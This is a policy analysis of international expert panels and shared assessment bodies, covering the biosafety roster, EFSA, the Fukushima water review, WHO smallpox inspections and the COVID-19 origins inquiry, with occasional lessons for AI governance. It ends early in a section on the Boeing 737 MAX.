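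By January 2005 the roster listed 549 experts from 68 governments, 401 of them with expertise in risk assessment or risk management. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report on the Roster of Biosafety Experts* (2005), no country had asked the secretariat for help finding an expert. None had asked for funding either, and no funding was available because the United Kingdom, the only donor, had asked the secretariat to spend its donation on something else. Countries could also contact experts directly, so a few may have used the roster without reporting it.

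The Parties responded by trying to improve the list. In March 2007 a liaison group of 18 people met in Lusaka, Zambia, to discuss its quality. They concluded that the roster's structure, its range of expertise and some of its criteria no longer suited what countries needed. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Fourth Liaison Group Meeting on Capacity-Building for Biosafety* (2008) contains their proposals:

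- Scientists would need a postgraduate degree and five years' experience, with separate minimum requirements for lawyers, policy specialists and administrators.
- Every nominee would submit a full CV and name three independent referees.
- The secretariat could send back nominations that were incomplete or fell short of the requirements.
- Governments that used an expert would have to evaluate the work, and the evaluation would be public.
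- Names would drop off the list after four years unless a government nominated them again.

In 2008 the Parties adopted most of these rules, had the secretariat delete every existing entry, and asked governments to start again. The new guidelines dropped the limit of 50. The decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Roster of biosafety experts*, also includes a reminder that "without funds the roster cannot operate".

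The new list was much shorter, with 87 names by the Parties' 2010 meeting and 129 by June 2012. Some of the missing experts may not have met the new standard, but others may have been left off only because nobody filled in the form, which three governments called laborious. None of the 129 specialised in social or economic questions.

Over the two years to 2012, the secretariat again received no requests for help in finding an expert, and the fund received no donations. Cambodia and Uganda sent in reports on work the fund had supported shortly before the 2010 meeting. These are the only two assignments the secretariat's 2005 and 2012 reports mention.

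The secretariat blamed the lack of money and the small number of import applications. It also cited a survey in which four developing or formerly communist countries (Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Saint Lucia and Slovakia) said they had not yet needed the roster. Only two other governments, Austria and Japan, had replied. All of the four except Saint Lucia were EU members, which already had a permanent agency to review modified crops for them. The survey is almost no evidence of demand in Africa or most of Asia.

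Higher standards could not have solved either problem the secretariat named, and they did not help ministries that had nobody to choose an expert or judge the advice. In 2012 the Parties extended the roster's mandate to include support for the treaty's own training work, and in 2016 they added people nominated for the treaty's expert groups, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House's *What has been done on the roster of experts*. Anyone planning a similar roster for AI should probably raise the money for assignments before collecting names.

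### Guidance that the Parties would not endorse

Written guidance is cheaper than visiting experts, and every ministry can use the same document. An expert group that met in Rome in 2005 thought general guidance on risk assessment was not a priority, because plenty already existed and it mainly needed collecting. In 2008 the Parties nevertheless set up a new group to write a "roadmap" to Annex III and guidance on particular organisms, such as modified trees and mosquitoes. The work took eight years. *When Policy Meets Practice* (Hokanson, 2019) gives the fullest account of it. Hokanson, a plant scientist at the University of Minnesota, observed the group from 2012 and is critical of the result.

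Governments nominated experts, and the head of the secretariat chose the members from among them, considering expertise, region, gender and the needs of developing countries. Experts from 26 countries served at some point. Twelve of those countries had approved at least one modified crop for planting by 2016, and eight had approved none. The other six belonged to the EU, which approves crops centrally. Fourteen more Parties had approved crops but had nobody in the group. Approvals are only a rough measure of experience, since a country can assess a crop thoroughly and then refuse it. Still, many members had probably never worked on a real application.

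The governments with the most experience were only observers. The United States had approved 17 kinds of crop, Canada eight, Argentina five and Australia four, but none of them had joined the Protocol. Bayer and Monsanto, which sold modified seeds, were also observers, as were several universities and other organisations. Observers could join the general discussion but could not help decide what to recommend, and at times they were not allowed to listen.

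This happened because the group followed the rules for the treaty's diplomatic meetings, where outsiders may speak but not vote. Hokanson thinks some Parties may also have wanted to prevent conflicts of interest. That was a reasonable worry, since Monsanto stood to gain from undemanding guidance. But the rule excluded American and Canadian regulators as well as the companies, and together they had most of the world's practical experience. A milder remedy is disclosure. Under newer rules from the Convention on Biological Diversity (2019), nominees to expert groups declare their interests on a form, and members must report any potential conflict that arises later.

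Forty-three of the 171 Parties, three other governments and ten organisations then tested the group's draft. The Parties had asked for tests on actual cases of risk assessment. The secretariat did not specify a method or ask about the testers' qualifications. Testers used a form to rate each part of the guidance from 1 to 5 on whether it was practical, useful, consistent with the Protocol and based on experience. Hokanson later sorted the ratings of the roadmap by whether a country had ever assessed a modified organism for commercial production.

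| Who rated the roadmap | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Developing countries that had never made such an assessment | 4.3 |
| All Parties that had never made one | 4.1 |
| All Parties that had made one | 3.6 |
| Developing countries that had made one | 3.1 |
| Australia, Canada and the United States | 2.1 |

Niger and Yemen, which had never assessed a modified organism, gave the roadmap full marks and sent no comments, while India gave it 2.25 and sent 48. Hokanson concludes that experienced countries liked it less because they could compare it with real assessments.

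Commercial interest could also explain some of the low scores. Brazil, Canada and the United States export modified crops and would gain if importers asked fewer questions. But Japan, a large importer, gave the roadmap only 2. Experience does not fully explain the scores either, because Norway and Cuba had both approved modified crops and rated the roadmap close to the maximum. Each group has so few countries that the averages are weak evidence.

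The testers sent in more than 775 comments on the guidance as a whole. Five members of the group, from China, Finland, Mexico, Moldova and Zimbabwe, decided which ones to accept. They published their reasons, but the full group never got to discuss many of these decisions.

A separate workshop in Washington in February 2016 came closer to a real test of the roadmap. Risk assessors from twelve places with experience, including the EU, each took a recent case and checked which of the roadmap's concepts had come up in it. Most had considered nearly half of the concepts, and only about 10 per cent were concepts that most had not considered. They thought the roadmap covered many of the right topics, but their main complaint was that its order and emphasis did not follow the process an assessor goes through. Some had criticised the guidance before, so they were not a neutral sample.

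The group's voting members unanimously recommended the final version, but in December 2016 the Parties declined to endorse it and only "took note" of it. Opponents complained that they had too little time to review the changes and that the text went beyond Annex III. They also feared that countries would feel obliged to follow the voluntary guidance if it were endorsed.

Gaugitsch, of Austria's environment agency, had argued for the guidance earlier that year, stressing that it was neither binding nor prescriptive. For each of the five steps, it explained the purpose, listed points to consider and linked to background reading, so it could also be used for training. Its supporters could add that beginners were the people who needed it. Assessors with twenty years' experience have little use for a roadmap, so low scores from them do not prove that it would not help a novice.

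Hokanson agrees that beginners need guidance most but thinks experienced assessors are better placed to write it. That seems right, and experts write most textbooks. The official test could not show whether the roadmap worked, because it asked beginners whether they liked it, not whether they could assess a crop with it. The secretariat could have given the same application to two groups of novices, only one of which had the roadmap, and asked experienced assessors to mark the results. Hokanson would rather have less experienced countries learn directly from a more experienced country they choose, much as the UAE learned from South Korea's nuclear regulator.

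The Parties later returned to written guidance, this time only on gene drives. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against malaria mosquitoes. In 2022 the Parties asked a new expert group for voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives, and in 2024 they welcomed that guidance at a meeting in Cali, Colombia. Hokanson had argued for basing guidance on real assessments, but nobody had yet released a gene-drive organism into the wild. Parties can evidently agree on guidance without that experience, at least when the subject is new to everyone and few countries have trade to protect.

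### The European Food Safety Authority

When a company wants to sell modified maize in the EU, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews the application once for all 27 members, so they do not need to search a roster for experts. A panel of outside scientists does the review with help from permanent staff. National authorities can comment on the application, and EFSA publishes its opinion.

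For a new modified crop sold as food or animal feed, EU law normally requires the company to submit a description of the inserted DNA, a comparison with the unmodified crop from field trials at eight or more sites, and a 90-day feeding study in rats. EFSA is supposed to finish its review within six months, but the time it spends waiting for the company to answer requests for more data does not count, so many reviews take years.

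EFSA has power over applicants because a company that ignores its questions risks losing a market of about 450 million people. The Protocol gives Malawi much the same right to demand data, but a company may decide that Malawi's seed market is not worth another field trial and withdraw.

EU countries have shared an assessor, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), for over twenty years despite strongly disagreeing about modified crops. After EFSA's review, national governments often fail to reach a qualified majority for or against a crop, so the European Commission decides. Since 2015, governments have also been able to ban the planting of an approved crop on their own territory for reasons other than safety, and more than half have done so. They have less freedom over imports, because an approval to sell a crop as food or feed covers the whole Union. Only one modified crop, a Bt maize,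 grows commercially in the EU, mostly in Spain.

EFSA depends heavily on studies that applicants design and pay for. It checks the methods and data but does not routinely repeat the experiments, so a gap in a company's field trials could lead all 27 governments to make the same mistake.

The EU has reduced this risk in several ways. Since 2021 companies have had to tell EFSA about safety studies when they commission them, which makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. EFSA publishes the studies, apart from confidential parts, and asks whether anyone has other relevant data. In exceptional cases the Commission can ask EFSA to commission its own study.

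Independent scientists can repeat a safety study, but the work is slow, and no agency could do it for every product. In 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats that had eaten a herbicide-tolerant maize. EFSA judged the study too weak to support its conclusions, and the journal retracted it the following year. The EU still paid for a new two-year feeding study of the same maize by scientists independent of the company. They found no harm, but their results came out more than six years after the original claim.

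A standing assessor is also expensive. EFSA, which is funded from the EU budget, spends well over 100 million euros a year on all its work, of which modified crops are a small part. The Protocol's fund for experts was empty in both 2005 and 2012.

A country outside the EU can read EFSA's opinions for free and use them to answer many questions about the protein and the inserted DNA in the maize. But most of the opinions concern crops that Europeans import for food or animal feed. A ministry deciding whether farmers may plant the maize would still have to find out about local insects and wild plants.

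### Shared assessment in Africa

A regional body could cover some of these local questions, because neighbouring countries often have similar pests, climates and farming methods. In 2014, ministers of the Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a trade bloc of 21 countries, adopted a policy under which a regional panel of experts would assess each application for commercial planting once, and each government would then make its own decision. This is similar to the European arrangement for planting but would give governments more freedom.

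More than a decade later, there is little public sign that the panel has assessed a crop. Assessing one for the whole region would be difficult because COMESA stretches from Tunisia to Zimbabwe, and one set of field trials could not represent all of its farmland. Its members also disagree about whether they want modified crops. According to Hokanson's list, only four of them (Egypt, Ethiopia, Sudan and Swaziland, now Eswatini) had approved one for planting by September 2018. Most companies would therefore gain little from a favourable regional opinion, and they would still have to persuade each government separately.

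The panel would rely on applicants' studies, as EFSA does, but would find it harder to insist on better ones. It could gain some influence if the members with the largest seed markets agreed to refuse any application the panel considered incomplete. Those members could also require companies to hold trials in several climate zones and share the results with every member, which would spare smaller countries the cost of repeating them.

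The African Biosafety Network of Expertise trains regulators and gives them technical advice, but leaves the assessment of each crop to national authorities. The African Union's development agency launched it in 2010 with money from the Gates Foundation. The network has its own staff and budget, so a ministry can ask for help without first finding a donor, which avoids the roster's main weakness. However, the network depends on the Gates Foundation, which has also paid for the development of modified crops for African farmers. A government might reasonably want a second opinion for this reason, though the funding does not make the network's advice wrong.

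Burkina Faso's experience shows why governments need advice on more than safety. Its farmers began growing Bt cotton commercially in 2008, and the crop controlled pests well. But its fibres were shorter than those of the country's usual cotton, which lowered the price, and the cotton companies started to abandon it in 2015. An assessment under Annex III would not normally have examined fibre length, because shorter fibres are not a risk to biodiversity or health.

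## Two expert panels on the Fukushima water release

In April 2021, Japan announced that it would release treated radioactive water from the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant into the ocean where Pacific island states fish. Unlike a country that imports modified maize, these states had no right to refuse. Most of them had no nuclear experts of their own, and over the next two years they heard from two outside panels. The IAEA convened one at Japan's request, and the islands' own regional organisation appointed the other. The panels disagreed about the release plan drawn up by TEPCO, the plant's operator.

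### The plan and the panels

TEPCO still has to cool the fuel that melted in 2011, and the water it uses becomes radioactive. By 2023 it had stored more than 1.3 million tonnes in about 1,000 tanks and was running out of room. Under its plan, a filtering plant called the Advanced Liquid Processing System (ALPS) removes most of the radioactive substances. ALPS cannot remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, because the tritium is part of the water molecules. TEPCO then dilutes the water more than a hundredfold, to 1,500 becquerels of tritium per litre (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). That is about a seventh of the World Health Organization's guideline for drinking water. It releases the diluted water about a kilometre offshore, over roughly 30 years.

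Japan and the IAEA agreed terms for a review in July 2021, three months after Japan decided to release the water. As Japan had requested, the IAEA reviewed only the safety of carrying out the plan. Its task force consists of agency staff and 11 experts from Argentina, Australia, Canada, China, France, the Marshall Islands, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and Vietnam, according to the IAEA's *Japan's ALPS Treated Water Release Continues to Comply with International Safety Standards* (2025). The task force therefore includes an expert from China, whose government opposed the release, and one from a Pacific island state. Unlike ordinary IAEA review missions, this one also included independent sampling and analysis.

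The Pacific Islands Forum, a group of 18 countries and territories that includes Australia and New Zealand, wanted its own advice. In September 2021 it demanded "full and complete disclosure" from Japan and announced that it would engage experts, according to Scoop's *Pacific Forum Members Hold Third Briefing With Japan*. PINA's *Pacific appoints panel of independent global experts on nuclear issues* (2022) lists the five scientists the Forum appointed the following March: the oceanographer Ken Buesseler, the marine scientist Robert Richmond, the radiation researcher Antony Hooker, Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress of an institute that studies nuclear proliferation, and Arjun Makhijani, head of an energy and environment institute.

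| | IAEA task force | Forum panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed it | The IAEA, after a request from Japan | The Pacific Islands Forum |
| Its question | Does the release meet IAEA safety standards? | Do the data support a release, and is there a better option? |
| Its data | Information from Japan and TEPCO, site visits and its own measurements | TEPCO's tank data, meetings with Japan and TEPCO, and a briefing from the IAEA |
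| Power to sample | Yes, with Japan's agreement | None |

A sceptic could find reasons to distrust either panel. The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and months before the first mission its director general, Rafael Grossi, had called the plan technically feasible and in line with international practice. The Forum paid its scientists an honorarium, according to fijivillage's *PIF will follow whatever the leaders agree on*, and was already worried about the release when it hired them.

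### The dispute over data

The Forum's scientists first wanted to know what was in the tanks. Fewer than 20 per cent of the tanks had complete published analyses, according to the Pacific Islands Forum Expert Panel's *Expert Memorandum of 8 March 2022* (2022). After meeting Japanese officials and an IAEA representative that June, the scientists wrote that the measurements concentrated on 10 of 62 radionuclides (radioactive forms of elements) and that TEPCO had never sampled 38 of the 62. According to the panel's *Expert Panel Executive Summary of June 2 Expert Meeting* (2023), nobody at the meeting expressed basic disagreement with these points, though this is only weak evidence that everyone agreed.

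The missing measurements mattered because of how TEPCO planned to show that the water was safe. For each radionuclide other than tritium, it divides the concentration C by the legal limit L. It then adds up the results, and the total must stay below 1:

C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + C₃/L₃ + … < 1

Suppose strontium-90 is at 40 per cent of its limit, caesium-137 at 35 per cent and iodine-129 at 30 per cent. Each would pass on its own, but the total is 105 per cent, so the water fails. A radionuclide that nobody has measured adds an unknown amount, which somebody has to check even though it may well be tiny.

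The scientists were not impressed with the 4.3 years of data that TEPCO eventually gave them. *Japan's wastewater dumping not urgent* (Chand, 2023) reports that the company had measured only a quarter of the tanks in that time and had hardly any measurements of sludge, and that some records had no tank number. The scientists also found "bizarre" readings of tellurium-127, which decays so fast that almost none should remain from 2011.

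The scientists said the IAEA thought these gaps mattered less because TEPCO could run the water through ALPS as often as necessary and test it just before release. The scientists replied that waiting until then was unsound because nobody had shown that ALPS could handle the dirtiest tanks.

The IAEA has the better argument about the safety of any one batch. If a batch fails its test, TEPCO can hold it back, even if no one knew much about it beforehand. But the test detects only the radionuclides it measures, so the list has to be right. TEPCO revised its plan and its impact assessment after comments from the task force, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, and it now measures about thirty radionuclides in every batch. The scientists' doubts about ALPS are more relevant to whether TEPCO can finish on schedule. When the releases began, about two-thirds of the stored water needed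 more treatment to meet the limits, and TEPCO started with water that already met them.

In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and would have a "negligible" radiological effect on people and the environment. It had examined TEPCO's dose estimates, the equipment, the monitoring and the supervision by Japan's regulator. TEPCO estimated that people living and fishing nearby would receive less than a ten-thousandth of the usual limit for the public, which is 1 millisievert a year.

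The IAEA acknowledged that the task force relied partly on information from the Japanese government and TEPCO. An error in TEPCO's records could therefore have misled both panels.

The Forum's scientists also questioned what TEPCO assumed about marine life. Tritium can become part of an animal's proteins, fats or DNA, where it may stay much longer than it does in water. The impact assessment originally left out this organically bound tritium. Japan added it after the scientists objected, but used a factor based on drinking water. The scientists wanted an assessment of ocean food chains.

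TEPCO was also raising sea creatures in tritiated water to see how much tritium they absorbed. It fed the bottom-dwelling fish commercial pellets, although wild fish eat worms and shellfish that would have taken up radioactive substances themselves. The scientists offered several times to design better experiments, but TEPCO refused, according to *Response of four Pacific Islands Forum Independent Expert Panel members* (2023), a July reply to the Japanese government. The refusal left the scientists unable to test their concern. The four members took it as proof that TEPCO did not want the data, but TEPCO could also have had other reasons, such as cost or delay.

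The fifth scientist, Hooker, did not sign, and the reply gives no reason. In June, when he was not speaking for the panel, he had said that he would eat fish that swam in the treated water, according to Islands Business' *Japan's Fukushima wastewater plan is safe, says expert on Pacific islands panel*. The article also cites an estimate by Nigel Marks, an Australian nuclear materials scientist, that the Pacific contains about 8.4 kilograms of tritium and that the plan would add less than 0.1 grams a year. Also in June, Hooker joined the other four in proposing an alternative to the release, which is consistent with his statement because he could consider the release safe and still prefer another plan.

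The Forum's scientists were good at finding assumptions others had overlooked, and Japan changed its assessment in response to at least one of their objections. They could not find out what was in an unsampled tank, because only TEPCO could let anyone open it.

### How independent sampling helped

The IAEA had much better access. In March 2022 its experts watched and helped with sampling from the tanks that held the first batch of water for release, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA finds Fukushima water sampling meets requirements*. In October 2023 they and experts from outside laboratories watched Japanese teams collect seawater, sediment, fish and seaweed near the plant. Laboratories in Canada, China and South Korea analysed these samples, as did the IAEA's own laboratories in Austria and Monaco. For water from the eighth batch, the outside laboratories were in China, South Korea,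 Switzerland and the United States. The IAEA (2025) found that both sets of results gave confidence in the Japanese measurements.

When several laboratories analyse the same water, the operator has little chance of misreporting its contents undetected. The Chinese laboratories were especially useful because China had banned Japanese seafood over the release and had no obvious reason to favour TEPCO. But laboratories can all agree about a sample that doesn't represent the rest of the tank. TEPCO therefore stirs and circulates the water before taking samples for the final test, and outsiders need to watch this step as well as receive the samples.

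The IAEA has also had an office at the plant since July 2023. Its staff there have checked the tritium in each of the first 17 batches, according to Energy Jobline (2026). In the 12 batches checked by May 2025, the tritium was far below Japan's operational limit. The comparisons between laboratories cover more radionuclides than these checks, but only in selected batches.

The task force made its eleventh mission to Japan in May 2026. *Visit of IAEA Officials and International Experts for a Review*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the task force confirmed the release was proceeding safely. The Japanese government is not a neutral source on the review, but the IAEA had published similar conclusions after earlier missions.

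These results are good evidence that the water released so far has met the standards. They are weaker evidence about the dirtiest tanks, and they do not show how radioactive substances move through food chains over decades, which the Forum scientists had asked about.

Japan had good reasons to let the IAEA in, since it wanted its neighbours to believe the results and customers there could stop buying Japanese fish. An AI developer with eager customers and no need to reassure foreign governments might not agree to similar access. The IAEA's successful sampling at Japan's invitation therefore does not show how to get samples from an unwilling operator.

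### The concrete alternative

In August 2022 the Forum's scientists suggested making concrete with the water. TEPCO would treat the water with ALPS as planned, then use the concrete in structures that few people touch, such as tsunami barriers or walls at the plant. Tritium's radiation travels only a few thousandths of a millimetre through concrete. Half of the remaining tritium decays every 12.3 years, so about 97 per cent would be gone in 60 years.

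The quantities are manageable. At 0.4 litres of water per kilogram of cement, using up the stored water would take about 3.25 million tonnes of cement, or 8 per cent of what Japan uses in a year. If 1 to 2 per cent of the country's concrete were made with this water, the tanks would be empty in four to eight years. TEPCO would still have to deal with new water from cooling the reactors.

TEPCO answered that it had considered concrete in 2016 and rejected it. But that option meant mixing untreated water into a cement-like material and burying it, which the Forum's scientists said they would have rejected too. The scientists also heard informal objections that the water was too salty and that some of it would evaporate, but they thought both problems were minor or solvable.

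The scientists claimed that doses from their concrete option would be "essentially zero", but they did not estimate how much tritium would escape by evaporation. Only part of the water in concrete binds chemically to the cement, and some of the rest evaporates as the concrete dries, taking tritium with it. The doses might still be tiny, but TEPCO also estimated tiny doses from the release.

The scientists say that neither TEPCO, the regulator nor the IAEA officially compared releasing the water with using it to make concrete. The IAEA had agreed to review the release Japan had chosen, so it didn't have to consider whether concrete was better. A government that wants a review to cover alternatives has to include them in the terms of reference.

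### Who should bear the risk

Better data could settle what is in a tank or how much tritium evaporates from concrete, but not whether Japan was entitled to expose other countries to even a very small risk.

IAEA guidance requires a planned release to be justified, meaning that its benefits to individuals and society should outweigh the harm. The Forum's scientists argued that other Pacific countries got no benefit, so for them any harm outweighed the benefit. Japanese officials had told the scientists that Japan had considered two other safety guides. In June 2023 Japan accepted that the guidance on justification was relevant too, but said that it required a benefit to society overall, not to each country. Japan also argued that the justification should cover the whole decommissioning of the plant, for which it needs the space under the tanks.

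The four scientists replied that if the whole Pacific region is one society, all of its governments should take part in the decision. This is a strong reply, because Japan was counting its neighbours as part of the society that benefited while keeping the decision to itself. But many nuclear plants release some tritium into shared seas, and few could continue under the scientists' own rule that every country on the shore must benefit.

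The IAEA largely stayed out of this argument. Grossi called the release a national decision for Japan and said that the report was "neither a recommendation nor an endorsement", according to JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association. The IAEA did not assess Japan's justification for the plan in the 2023 report, because Japan had chosen the plan before asking for the review. One of the Forum's scientists accused the agency of "ignoring one of its own fundamental principles", according to RNZ's *PIF panelist hits back at IAEA 'Fukushima is safe' decision* (2023).

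Damage to reputations involves both kinds of disagreement. The four scientists pointed out that Japanese fishing communities still opposed the release after a reported offer of 50 billion yen, and that South Koreans had panicked about salt. Fishers can lose income because customers are afraid, even if the fish are safe. It is reasonable to count that loss as a harm, but a panel can then add to the harm by raising the alarm.

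### How the island governments chose

The island governments had to choose between two panels that had answered partly different questions, and they had few staff who could tell where the panels really contradicted each other. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan held six briefings for these governments and the Forum's secretariat. A few Pacific leaders came to support the plan after hearing from Japanese officials.

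Fiji's prime minister, Sitiveni Rabuka, accepted the IAEA's report in August 2023. *Rabuka, PIF undermine credibility of Pacific experts over Japan's nuclear waste dumping* (Vosayaco, 2023) quotes a campaigner at the Pacific Network on Globalisation who called the endorsement a "blatant disregard" of the Forum's own experts. The Forum avoided taking a side. In a statement before the first release on 24 August, it noted the IAEA's finding, expressed appreciation for the scientists' advice and acknowledged that views still differed, PINA reported.

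The United States Institute of Peace article *Japan-Pacific Islands Summit* reports that some leaders who opposed the release asked why Japan could not store the water at home. France and the United States had tested nuclear weapons in the Pacific, and islanders had lived with the consequences. A government with that history has reason to question accepting another country's waste, even if the dose is negligible.

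The Forum later moved closer to the IAEA. In July 2024 its leaders signed a declaration with Japan that recognised the agency as "the authority on nuclear safety". Japan had decided to help build the region's scientific capacity through the IAEA, and the Forum's leaders asked for Pacific organisations to be involved (Japan and the Pacific Islands Forum, 2024). This is understandable for governments that cannot check the science themselves, since the IAEA has laboratories, inspectors and a permanent staff. But it also leaves them dependent on an agency whose review did not cover their main objection.

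In August 2024 the Forum's foreign ministers agreed to reinstate the panel, according to PINA. Mark Brown, the prime minister of the Cook Islands and the Forum's chair at the time, wanted scientists in the region to be able to do monitoring like the IAEA's or work alongside the agency. But the Forum's leaders postponed the decision until their 2025 meeting, according to Islands Business' *Reinstatement of Fukushima expert panel to be discussed next year* (2024).

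Ligaiula (2025) reported that campaigners were still asking the Pacific Islands Forum's leaders to bring the panel back when they met in September 2025. The leaders' statement on the water did not mention the panel. They welcomed a plan for the Pacific Community, the region's scientific and technical agency, to interpret data on nuclear discharges over the long term, according to the *Forum Communiqué* (2025). The agency was also negotiating a memorandum with the IAEA. A permanent team could build experience that five part-time advisers could not, but it would need the right to take samples or at least to watch others take them. In August 2026, three years after the first release, the Forum's foreign ministers were still working on this long-term approach, according to PINA (2026).

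## Cases where one or two parties controlled the evidence

The Pacific Islands Forum's scientists needed TEPCO's permission to open its tanks. International reviewers of smallpox research, the origin of COVID-19 and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner depended just as heavily on one or two parties for evidence. The smallpox inspectors got access, the COVID-19 scientists mostly did not, and the aviation regulators could have asked for more evidence than they did.

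### Smallpox

After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed or handed over their samples of variola, the virus that causes it. Since the mid-1980s, only two countries have officially kept any. The United States keeps its stock at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and Russia keeps its stock at VECTOR, a state research centre in Koltsovo, Siberia. The two governments also run these laboratories and keep the records of the work done there.

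An advisory committee that WHO convened in 1999, with members from all its regions, oversees every experiment with live variola virus. A laboratory that wants to test a new drug on the virus, for example, needs approval from the committee's scientific subcommittee. The committee also oversees sequencing of the virus's genome and the supply of its DNA to other researchers, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

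WHO also sends independent experts to inspect both sites. In a 2007 resolution, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, asked for an inspection of each site every two years. WHO has to publish the reports after removing sensitive details, according to its *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. It cannot force the laboratories in Atlanta and Koltsovo to admit inspectors. But many governments have wanted the last stocks destroyed, and the Assembly keeps revisiting the question. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus for research, and it plans another review by 2029. Either country would find it harder to defend keeping its stocks if it had turned inspectors away.

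WHO (2018) describes a five-day inspection in Atlanta in May 2017. The inspectors toured the high-containment laboratory and the hospital unit where CDC would isolate an infected worker, and two of them entered the vault that holds the virus. They read logbooks and minutes, and checked archived video of staff moving material against the written procedure. Two people from VECTOR observed the inspection but did not attend the team's private discussions.

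The problems were mostly small. Trainers had not signed off training records, and the air-hose connectors on protective suits had repeatedly trapped gloves, a fault CDC was already fixing. The team found nothing new that needed immediate correction and judged that the site met international standards. CDC did not hand over one document, a protocol for checking the fumigation of the hospital rooms, so the inspectors left that point open. They also never saw anyone work with the virus, because WHO schedules inspections for the annual maintenance shutdown, when inspectors can enter areas that are normally hard to reach but laboratory work has stopped. WHO (2026) reports that the most recent Atlanta inspection, in spring 2026, again found nothing that needed immediate correction.

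Inspectors have also approved the Russian site, VECTOR. One team concluded that it could work safely with the virus if it strictly applied its current protocols, according to UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency*. But WHO lists no inspection there between February 2019 and October 2023, a gap more than twice as long as the required interval. The pandemic probably explains part of the gap, since Atlanta also went three years without an inspection. In September 2019, during the gap, a gas explosion during repairs started a fire at VECTOR. Russian officials said that no dangerous material was in that part of the building, but the next inspection was four years later. Still, Russia let inspectors in again in 2023 and 2025, when its relations with Western governments were very poor.

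WHO inspects only the two declared sites. In July 2014, a government scientist clearing out a cold-storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s. Two contained virus that could still grow. The United States had unknowingly kept smallpox virus outside its approved site in Atlanta for decades, and no inspection of that site could have revealed it. CDC destroyed the vials the following year while WHO representatives watched.

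David Evans and Ryan Noyce of the University of Alberta in Canada then showed that a laboratory might not need either country's stock. They rebuilt horsepox, a relative of variola that is not known to harm people, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to make a vaccine from horsepox, funded the work, which cost about 100,000 dollars. Evans told WHO's committee about the work in late 2016, after he had finished it. The committee had no say beforehand because it approves experiments on variola, not on horsepox. WHO's rules bar anyone from synthesising variola, and bar all laboratories except the two that keep the stocks from holding more than a fifth of its genome, but WHO does not inspect the companies that sell DNA.

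### The origin of COVID-19

WHO got much less access in Wuhan, where doctors identified the first known COVID-19 cases in December 2019. Chinese hospitals had the early patients' records, and Chinese scientists had taken samples at the Huanan seafood market, which many of those patients had links to. Two laboratories in the city, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and one run by the local Center for Disease Control, kept their own staff and safety records.

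WHO could ask for evidence from the Wuhan Institute of Virology but could not demand it. Foreign experts visited in early 2021 on terms that WHO and China had agreed. The institute's representatives told them that its staff followed the proper procedures, but the experts did not inspect the laboratory. They had to accept this verbal assurance without the kind of training records that WHO reads in Atlanta.

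Later that year WHO set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO), a panel of 27 experts from different countries. SAGO met 52 times before it reported in June 2025. WHO had asked three governments for more information, but according to its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the group worked mainly from published papers and had no original raw data from any source.

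| What WHO asked for | Government | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic sequences of the virus from more than 500 early patients | China | Not released |
| More detail on animals sold at Wuhan's markets, including where they came from and how scientists tested them | China | Not shared |
| Staff health records, safety records and audits from the two laboratories, and interviews with staff | China | Refused |
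| The data behind intelligence reports on the virus's origin | United States | Not provided |
| The data behind a similar German report | Germany | Germany replied that it was still preparing the report |

China proposed that similar investigations take place at laboratories in other countries. It did share some evidence. Chinese scientists tested 43,850 samples that blood donors in Wuhan had given before the first known cases, and reported that none contained antibodies to the virus. This suggests that the virus had not spread widely in the city before those cases.

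With what it had, SAGO assessed four explanations:

- **Infection from an animal.** SAGO found this the best supported, whether people caught the virus directly from bats or from another animal in between. It could not tell when or where this happened, or whether the Huanan market was the starting point or only a place where the virus spread quickly.
- **An accident during research.** SAGO could neither confirm this nor rule it out, because it had no records from the laboratories.
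- **Imported frozen food.** SAGO had seen no new evidence for this since its first report in 2022.
- **Deliberate engineering followed by a leak.** SAGO found that natural evolution could readily explain the virus's unusual features, though the biology did not disprove engineering.

Some of the best evidence for an animal origin came out late. Chinese scientists swabbed the market in January 2020 but did not release some of the genetic data until 2023. Foreign researchers then found that some stalls had both traces of the virus and DNA from animals that can catch it. This does not prove that the animals were infected, but it made an animal origin look more likely. A government that holds back data is therefore not necessarily hiding evidence of guilt.

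The missing records also limit how far readers can rely on SAGO's main conclusion. Scientists had published plenty of research on animals and the market, but the best evidence for or against a laboratory accident was in the laboratories' own files. If there had been an accident, the published literature would be very unlikely to contain proof of it. SAGO said it had seen only speculation in favour of an accident, and it was right not to treat this as evidence that none had happened.

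Members of the group disagreed about the report. Three, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO to leave their names off it, as did a fourth person who had resigned two weeks earlier. A Cuban member kept her name on it but objected to considering a laboratory accident at all.

In 2024 WHO published a framework by SAGO, its advisory group on the origins of new pathogens. The framework sets out what to investigate when a new pathogen appears, including whether a laboratory accident might have caused the first cases, but it gives WHO no new right to see the results. IPS (2025) reported criticism that SAGO had added almost nothing to what independent investigators had already found about the origins of COVID-19. That may be fair, but SAGO also publicly recorded which governments had withheld what information. Such a record is useful when a shared body cannot compel anyone to answer.

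### The Boeing 737 MAX

A country that buys airliners rarely checks the design from scratch. The regulator in the manufacturer's home country certifies the aircraft, and other regulators accept that certificate, often after little technical work of their own. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the home regulator was the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing had the design data, and foreign regulators relied on what Boeing and the FAA chose to point out.

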